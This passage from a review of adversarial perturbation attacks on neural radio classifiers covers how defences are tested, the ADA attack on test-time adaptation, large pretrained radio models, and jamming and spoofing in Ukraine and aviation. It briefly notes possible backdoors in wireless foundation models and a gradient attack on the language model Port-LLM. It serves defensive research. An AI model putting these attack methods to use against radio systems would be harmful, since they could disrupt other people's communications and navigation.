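The attack on the built-in quantiser is only a partial test of the defence. It used the defended classifier's gradient but, as far as the paper describes it, did not account for the random choice of codewords. A similar weakness in the attacks protected the neural 5G receivers at first, until Saini, Mohammadi and Gerstacker designed attacks that avoided the vanishing gradient. Garuso and Kokalj-Filipovic describe no attack on the signal-rebuilding version that includes the rebuilding step.

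Kim and colleagues do not report recomputing their perturbations against the classifier trained on noisy copies. Sinha and Soysal gave the attacker and the defender separate generators but do not say whether the attacker's was trained against the hardened classifier. The modest results for adversarial training are therefore the best supported, and the larger gains from the newer defences may shrink if the attacker adapts to them.

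### Computing time and changing channels

Adversarial training takes a lot of computation, but only once, and the finished network runs as fast as before. On the same graphics card, Liu and colleagues needed 14.68 hours for adversarial training and 1.21 hours to train the denoiser. However, the denoiser has to process every signal. Judging by its dimensions, and assuming the usual proportions for this type of network, it has nearly 5 million parameters, compared with about 80,000 for the classifier. The paper doesn't report a running time, which would matter more than training time for a small battery-powered radio.

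Voting is slow because 20 copies require 20 classifications. Running them one after another would take about 6 milliseconds at the speed Sagduyu, Shi and Erpek measured on a small computer. Gopalakrishnan and Hailes also found trade-offs between robustness, clean accuracy and computing time when they applied adversarial training and smoothing to Wi-Fi sensing.

A defence may also stop working when the channel changes. Owfi, Bamdad and colleagues (2025), in *Adapt under Attack and Domain Shift*, use meta-learning, which prepares a network to learn a new task from few examples. They combined five attack methods with 11 substitute networks to make 55 kinds of perturbation, and used 50 for training. For each of these, the program briefly trains a copy of the classifier, tests it on other signals, and then adjusts the original so that such copies do better.

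After deployment, the classifier adapts to the new channel using a few labelled signals, which could come from pilots, and many unlabelled ones. A second network is trained to distinguish old signals from new ones, while the classifier's early layers are trained to prevent this. This makes the classifier rely on features that both sets share.

Owfi and colleagues trained on the older RadioML data and tested on perturbed signals from the newer set, using seven modulations found in both. The table gives accuracy under attack. Guessing among the seven would be right 14% of the time.

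| Training before deployment | No adaptation | Adaptation with 10 labelled signals per modulation |
|---|---|---|
| Clean signals | 20.4% | 43.9% |
| Ordinary adversarial training | 34.0% | 48.0% |
| Meta-learning | 46.4% | 60.9% |

Adaptation raised accuracy by 14 to 24 points, so a defence that never adapts can be much less effective on a new channel. Adapting the meta-learned classifier took less than half a second with five labelled signals per modulation. The adversarially trained classifier needed 15 labelled signals per modulation and 1.7 seconds to reach a similar accuracy.

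The attacks in this test were black-box and not adaptive. Owfi and colleagues call them unseen, but only the combinations of attack method and substitute network were new. Only five of the 55 combinations were held out of training, so every attack method must also have appeared in training with other substitute networks. The reported results don't include clean accuracy.

### Adaptation as a new route for attack

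In test-time adaptation, the receiver updates its network with the unlabelled signals it is classifying, usually in batches, so one signal can affect how the network classifies the others. In *ADA*, Rifat, De Lucia and colleagues exploit this by perturbing some signals in a batch so that the updated network misclassifies the unperturbed ones.

The attack moves the network's internal representations of different modulations towards a common centre, which makes them harder to separate. It also makes the network confident about the perturbed signals, because some adaptation methods ignore signals it is uncertain about. The attacker needs no labels and doesn't have to know which adaptation method the receiver uses.

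The test covered 24 modulations and three adaptation methods, with signals processed in batches of 64. With 10% of the signals perturbed, one method did 9.23% worse on the untouched signals than a network that never adapted. With 40% perturbed, all three did no better than random guessing. At 20%, the attack did up to 20.3% more damage than an earlier one from image recognition, but only 3.12% more against the method that filters out uncertain signals. The attack also takes time to compute, and when the attacker could use only 25 gradient steps instead of 100, adapting could still be better than not adapting.

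The attacker in this study knows the network's parameters before adaptation and can read the rest of the batch, which suggests an insider. An outsider could supply part of a batch by transmitting, but would have to design the perturbation without seeing the other signals and send it over a radio channel. Rifat and colleagues did not test this weaker attacker. A receiver could limit the risk by checking each update against a few trusted signals, such as pilots, and restoring the old parameters if accuracy falls.

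### Large pretrained radio models

Researchers have tested large pretrained radio models mainly for robustness to changes in the channel and hardware. *RFPrompt* (Uddin, Seyfi and Afghah, 2026) studied the Large Wireless Model, trained on 9.2 million spectrograms. With a new output stage but its original parameters unchanged, the model did poorly on real recordings with fading, interference and hardware faults. Adding small trainable inputs, called prompts, improved the results without changing the original parameters. The tests did not include perturbations designed to deceive the model.

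This way of adapting models could help an attacker. If many users build on the same public model and leave most of its parameters unchanged, the attacker already has a close substitute for each user's network. *Multi-Modal Data-Enhanced Foundation Models for Prediction and Control in Wireless Networks* (2026) warns that such models could become single points of failure and that their many redundant parameters leave room for hidden backdoors. The paper leaves defences to future research.

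*Trustworthy GenAI over 6G* (2025) reports an attack on Port-LLM, a large language model adapted to choose the best position for a movable antenna. The attacker used gradients to alter the channel measurements and kept adjusting the perturbation as the model trained. The attack degraded the model's predictions, and a proposed defence made them more stable. This is a useful first test, but it covers one model and one task, and the perturbation did not have to cross a radio channel.

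### What a credible test should report

A reader can judge a defence only if the study reports at least the following:

- **Clean accuracy:** the results with and without the defence on the same signals, broken down by SNR and modulation, since an average can hide the loss of a pair such as QAM16 and QAM64.
- **Attack strength:** the signal-to-perturbation ratio at the classifier, over a range that reaches the point where the defence fails, with Gaussian noise of the same power for comparison.
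- **Adaptive attack:** a white-box attack on the complete defence, with enough steps that more would do no further damage, and a black-box attack as a check. If the black-box attack does more damage, the white-box attack is probably following a poor gradient.
- **The worst result:** accuracy when the attacker may choose the best attack for each signal. *Explainable Deep Learning Based Adversarial Defense for Automatic Modulation Classification* (2025) also reports an average over four attacks, but a real attacker would choose the most damaging one.
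- **A baseline:** adversarial training with the same data and permitted perturbation, tested with an equally strong attack.
- **Rejected signals:** how often the defence abstains or raises a false alarm on clean signals.
- **Running costs:** time and memory on the radio that would use the defence, and the labelled signals it needs after the channel changes.
- **A radio link:** results over the air, or at least through simulated channels that differ from those used in training.

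## What is known from real conflicts, networks and products

Reports from wars and commercial networks often merge three claims: that jamming is common, that AI helps people detect or direct it, and that someone has deceived a radio's neural network with a perturbation. There is strong public evidence that jamming is common. There is fair evidence that people use AI in and around jamming, but little on how well it works. As of early December 2026, there is no publicly known case of a perturbation attack outside research.

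### Jamming and spoofing in Ukraine

For *Mapping the MilTech War*, a study for the French institute Ifri, Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues (2026) interviewed soldiers, commanders and developers about the technology used in the war in Ukraine. They describe Russian jamming as centralised, with transmitters of several kilowatts that cover whole areas and cut off satellite communications at altitudes above 2 km. Ukrainian jamming is concentrated near the front and less centralised, which makes it harder to coordinate.

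According to the study, Russian jamming reportedly cut the accuracy of Excalibur, an artillery shell guided by satellite navigation, from 70% to 6% at the height of Ukraine's 2023 offensive. These figures come from an interview with experts at one organisation, not from published firing records, so they are better evidence that jamming had a large effect than of how large it was.

An attacker can spoof a satellite signal instead of jamming it, by sending false signals that make the receiver calculate the wrong position. Engineers at a research institute in Kyiv told Kostiuk and colleagues that Russia's newer navigation antennas have made ordinary broadband jamming largely ineffective. Ukraine has therefore moved towards spoofing and corrupted data packets meant to overload the receiver.

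*The Silent Electronic Battleground Shaping the Future of Warfare* (MacDonald and Nikolaienko, 2026), a Wall Street Journal article, reports that two Russian ballistic missiles aimed at a government site in Kyiv fell into the Dnipro River. A Ukrainian jamming unit called Night Watch says its Lima system diverted them. Around the same time, many phones in Kyiv showed their users as being in Peru. This is good evidence that someone was spoofing satellite navigation over the city, but the claim that the spoofing brought down the missiles comes from the unit itself.

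Spoofing works even on receivers that don't use a neural network. A conventional navigation receiver uses known formulas to calculate its position from the arrival times of satellite signals, and the spoofer sends signals that make the calculated position wrong. Reports of spoofing are therefore not evidence of perturbation attacks, even when the spoofer uses AI to plan its transmissions.

### Interference with aircraft and homes

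Civil aviation has the best figures because aircraft record the loss of a GPS signal automatically. According to *GNSS Radio Frequency Interference Safety Risk Assessment* (2026) by IATA, the airlines' trade association, aircraft lost the signal 28.1 times per 1,000 flights in 2021, 39.9 in 2023 and a provisional 57.1 in 2025. IATA counted about 1.5 million losses in 30.7 million flights between August 2021 and December 2025. Solar storms and reflected signals can also cause losses, so not all of these were due to jammers. IATA names military forces as the main source of deliberate interference.

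The rate per flight rose by 43% between 2023 and 2025. Careen, IATA's head of operations, gives an increase of 60% since 2023 in his presentation *Safe Flight Operations in a more fragmented and conflicted world*, but his figure counts events, so growth in the number of recorded flights may explain part of the difference. He also notes that aircraft have other ways to navigate and that losing GPS mainly adds work for pilots and controllers.

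The EU's aviation regulator, EASA (2026), uses data that aircraft broadcast about themselves to map interference. Each broadcast includes a rating of the aircraft's position data from 0 to 11, where 11 means an error of at most 7.5 metres and 0 means an uncertainty of more than 20 nautical miles. EASA treats 7 as the boundary between good and bad. It suspects jamming when several aircraft in the same area have bad ratings after a long enough period of good ones, which helps to rule out a single faulty receiver. It suspects spoofing when an aircraft appears to move at an impossible speed. On 25 November 2026, its list of the most affected airspace over the previous 30 days had 49 entries, including Ankara, Yangon, Warsaw and Helsinki.

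Counts of incident reports are less reliable because they depend on the reporting rules. India recorded 1,951 cases between November 2023 and November 2025, according to GPS World's *IATA sounds alarm over rising GNSS interference*, but the count began only when the regulator made reporting compulsory. In Europe, EASA now advises airlines that they need not report jamming that had no effect on safety, so a fall in European reports would not prove that jamming had decreased.

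The cause of a single incident can also remain uncertain. *Dozens of aircraft affected by suspected GPS jamming over The Netherlands* (Noëth, 2026) describes a disruption on 9 November 2026 in which jamming was only suspected. Even so, EASA called interference a regular occurrence, especially near conflict zones, when it announced a joint action plan with the air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL in March 2026.

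There is less evidence of jamming in burglaries. In 2024, police in Edina, Minnesota, suspected that burglars had jammed Wi-Fi during a series of break-ins to stop wireless cameras from sending pictures. A gap in the footage doesn't prove jamming, since a camera can also lose power or its internet connection. Jamming a camera also doesn't require AI.

### What AI does where there is jamming

MacDonald and Nikolaienko report that Russia and Ukraine keep changing frequencies to jam each other and avoid being jammed, and that both are "increasingly using AI to do that". This is the strongest public statement that AI is used in the jamming itself. The contest they describe resembles simulated ones between learning radios and learning jammers, but "AI" could mean anything from software that finds a free frequency to a program that learns an opponent's habits.

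Kostiuk and colleagues describe a smaller role for AI, mainly speeding up data processing, target recognition and navigation. They list cognitive electronic warfare, in which a system selects its own frequencies and data protocols, among the things Ukraine should plan for. Their study appeared eight months before the newspaper article, so the use of AI may have grown in between.

Much of the AI on the battlefield processes camera images rather than radio signals. Kakissis (2026), in *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war*, reports that both sides use AI-powered drones. Valle (2026), in *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina*, describes drones that people still fly by hand but whose neural networks recognise objects and steer the last stretch to the target. Kostiuk and colleagues write that this stretch is a few hundred metres long and that jamming or terrain often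 cuts the radio link there. According to the newsletter Trench Art, Ukrainian developers began working on such systems in mid-2023 because of jamming.

These drones show that jamming has encouraged the use of AI, but a radio perturbation cannot change the output of a network that receives only pictures. An opponent would have to change what the camera records.

A product's name can also mislead. The Ukrainian jamming system Ai-Petri is named after a mountain in Crimea, not after artificial intelligence. Mukhina (2026), in *Ai-Petri’s maker began building EW gear after Russia took Crimea in 2014*, reports that some 400 units along the front have it.

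### Learned systems and their makers' claims

Companies and armed forces rarely publish test results for systems that recognise signals. One of the more detailed descriptions comes from the French defence company Thales. *AI for Electromagnetic Warfare* (Courtat, Deveraux and colleagues, 2026) presents Com*, a tool that identifies communication signals in four steps.

1. It computes a signature, a compact description of the signal. Engineers can choose what the signature contains, or a neural network can learn it.
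2. It compares the signature with those of known signals in a database.
3. If the signal doesn't match a registered type, the tool labels it "unknown" and may suggest similar types.
4. An operator decides what the signal is and can add a new type from a few examples.

The "unknown" label makes Com* an open-set classifier, like the jamming detector CITADEL. Courtat and colleagues claim that comparing signatures makes the tool "inherently protected against external attacks", but give no test results to support this.

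There are reasons to doubt the claim. If a neural network computes the signature, a perturbation can alter it just as it alters a classifier's output. A sender could try to make its signal resemble another type, or change it enough to be labelled "unknown". The "unknown" label would hide the signal less well, because it would draw an expert's attention. An enemy could also exploit the system's ability to learn from a few examples by transmitting misleading ones, although the operator might notice them.

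They also recommend a more convincing defence, which is to run conventional processing in parallel with the learned processing in some cases and merge the results. An attacker then has to mislead two different methods with the same signal. How much this helps would depend on how the system resolves disagreements and whether the conventional method can identify the signal at all.

Thales also expects AI to optimise jamming signals in real time against several threats at once. Automation could plausibly help, since a receiver that monitors radar may have to sort tens of millions of pulses per second. The company gives no measurements of how much better the jamming works.

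Drone detectors are closer to everyday use at the front. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s New Drone Scanner Lets Operators Watch Russian FPV Video Feeds* describes the DroneSensor Providence scanner. Its maker, December1, claims it can track drones up to 30 km away, show their video to the operator and pass targeting data to jammers. Conventional signal processing can do all this, so these abilities are not evidence that the scanner uses a neural network.

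StrategyPage's *Ukrainian Electronic Intelligence Innovation* (2026) describes a larger Ukrainian system that combines detection, identification and jamming. Operators can control dozens of devices remotely and use intercepted video to tell within seconds whether a drone is Russian or Ukrainian. The account is weak evidence because it relies on unnamed experts and offers no data. If it is accurate, the video also protects the system against perturbations, because a signal that deceives the classifier but still carries a clear picture would not deceive an operator watching the video.

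In the United States, the Army's signal-sorting prototypes and DARPA's work on identifying transmitters show military interest in learned systems since at least 2018. Adoption appears to be slow. In JED's *How AI Is Rewriting the Rules of EW* (2026), the electronic-warfare specialist Karen Zita Haigh warns that institutional barriers are holding the technology back. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *AI and machine learning take center stage in electronic warfare* also describes cognitive electronic warfare as a future capability. Classified systems could be further along than these sources indicate.

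### Has anyone used a perturbation attack in the field?

No public report documents a perturbation attack on a radio's neural network in a war, a commercial network or a crime. *Real-World Adversarial Attacks on RF-Based Drone Detectors* (2025) describes an attack that the researchers carried out themselves. It is still relevant because it targeted detectors meant to find drones from their radio signals, a task with obvious military uses.

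The lack of public cases is weak evidence that no such attack has happened. An army that finds a working perturbation has good reason to keep it secret, since the opponent could retrain or replace the network. The victim also has reason to stay silent, because an announcement would confirm to the attacker that the method works. RAND, the American research organisation, draws a similar lesson from the contest over radio and radar in the Second World War, where success depended on how quickly a side recognised that the enemy had defeated one of its devices and stopped using it.

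The victim may not notice an attack, because a perturbation can look like noise or a poor channel and its only visible effect may be a wrong label. To prove an attack, investigators would need a recording of the I/Q samples and a copy of the network. They would then have to show that the suspicious part of the signal misleads this network far more than noise of the same power does. Aircraft, by contrast, broadcast signs of GPS interference to anyone with a suitable receiver.

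The lack of public reports is only weak evidence that such attacks have not happened if they would usually be kept secret. Suppose, for illustration, that someone thinks there is a 20% chance that such attacks have happened, and a 95% chance that they would have stayed secret if they had. Finding no reports should lower the 20% only to about 19%. If the chance of secrecy were 10%, it should fall to about 2%. Secrecy about electronic warfare is probably closer to the first case.

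Other evidence is more useful for judging how likely the attacks are. If few learned radio systems are in use, as Haigh's warning suggests, there are few targets. The laboratory tests showed that the attacker also needs the network or a close substitute, knowledge of the channel and a suitable position. The network is easier to obtain in war, because armies capture each other's equipment and might extract the network's parameters from it.

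### Why simpler methods may be enough

Jamming with plain noise requires no knowledge of the neural network and also works against conventional receivers. In simulations of 5G receivers by Saini, Mohammadi and Gerstacker, the most efficient perturbation needed about a seventh of the power that noise did. A noise jammer can make up the difference by transmitting seven times the power or, in open space, by moving about 60% closer to the receiver. For an army with transmitters of several kilowatts, this may be easier than obtaining the network.

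Plain jammers can also be small. Euromaidan Press' *Russia is bolting jammers onto its Shahed drones* quotes Ukraine's first deputy defence minister as saying that Russia has fitted some of its long-range attack drones with jammers to suppress the drones sent to intercept them. A US analyst called the early results mixed. Plain jamming suits this use because the attack drone carries the transmitter close to the interceptors.

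Deceiving a classifier may not achieve what the attacker wants. In *Targeted Adversarial Examples Against RF Deep Classifiers*, a perturbation misled a neural network but not a conventional demodulator. An attacker trying to bring down a drone by jamming has to break its control link, and making some other receiver mislabel a signal does not do that.

The side under attack also has simple options, such as changing frequency or not using radio at all. Kostiuk and colleagues found that units able to detect interference and adjust their frequencies in real time survived longer. Fibre-optic drones, which became important in Ukraine in 2024, exchange commands and video with the operator through a thin cable that unwinds behind them, so they have no radio link for an opponent to jam or detect.

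Kostiuk and colleagues call electronic warfare essential to the survival of troops, though they also write at one point that the fibre-optic drone made the electronic-warfare race obsolete. The first view is more convincing, because the cable protects only the drone that trails it, and other drones, communications and satellite navigation still depend on radio. Defenders increasingly rely on physical interception against fibre-optic and autonomous drones.

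Strong jamming reveals the transmitter's position and can cut off friendly communications, which could make perturbations attractive later. Kostiuk and colleagues describe a move towards software that records enemy signals, analyses them and computes a waveform that achieves a specific effect with less power. They present this as a way to keep up with changing navigation and communication protocols, not as an attack on neural networks. If learned receivers became common, an army with such software would already have part of what it needs to attack them.

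### Official guidance and the law

Official advice on satellite navigation relies on backups. EASA asks the organisations that run air traffic services to keep ground-based navigation aids working, and asks pilots to check their position without using satellites. It also wants all spoofing events reported, even those that did not affect safety, because they can reveal new methods. In a learned radio system, a second source of information likewise limits the damage when the first is wrong.

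Guidance on attacks against machine learning is more general. In 2025 the US standards institute, NIST, published a revised taxonomy that covers evasion and poisoning and classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge. The European standards body ETSI published baseline security requirements for AI systems the same year, which include assessing threats, securing the supply chain, testing models and monitoring them in use. Both help builders find gaps, such as a pretrained model from an unknown source. Neither sets a signal-to-perturbation ratio that a radio network must withstand, so a builder could follow both without running the comparative tests that a radio defence needs.

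Laws against jamming apply whether or not the jammer uses AI. In the United States, the Communications Act prohibits deliberate interference with licensed radio communications, and federal law also bans the sale and use of jammers by the public. In the United Kingdom, the Wireless Telegraphy Act 2006 makes it an offence to use equipment to interfere deliberately with wireless communications. A separate transmitter that sends a perturbation to disrupt someone's link would probably fall under these rules even at low power, because they prohibit deliberate interference. A sender that perturbs its own signal within the terms of its licence is in a different position, because it may deceive an eavesdropper without disrupting anyone's communications.

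Such laws do little against foreign armed forces. IATA notes that some states continue to jam and spoof civil aviation even though ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, has asked them to stop.
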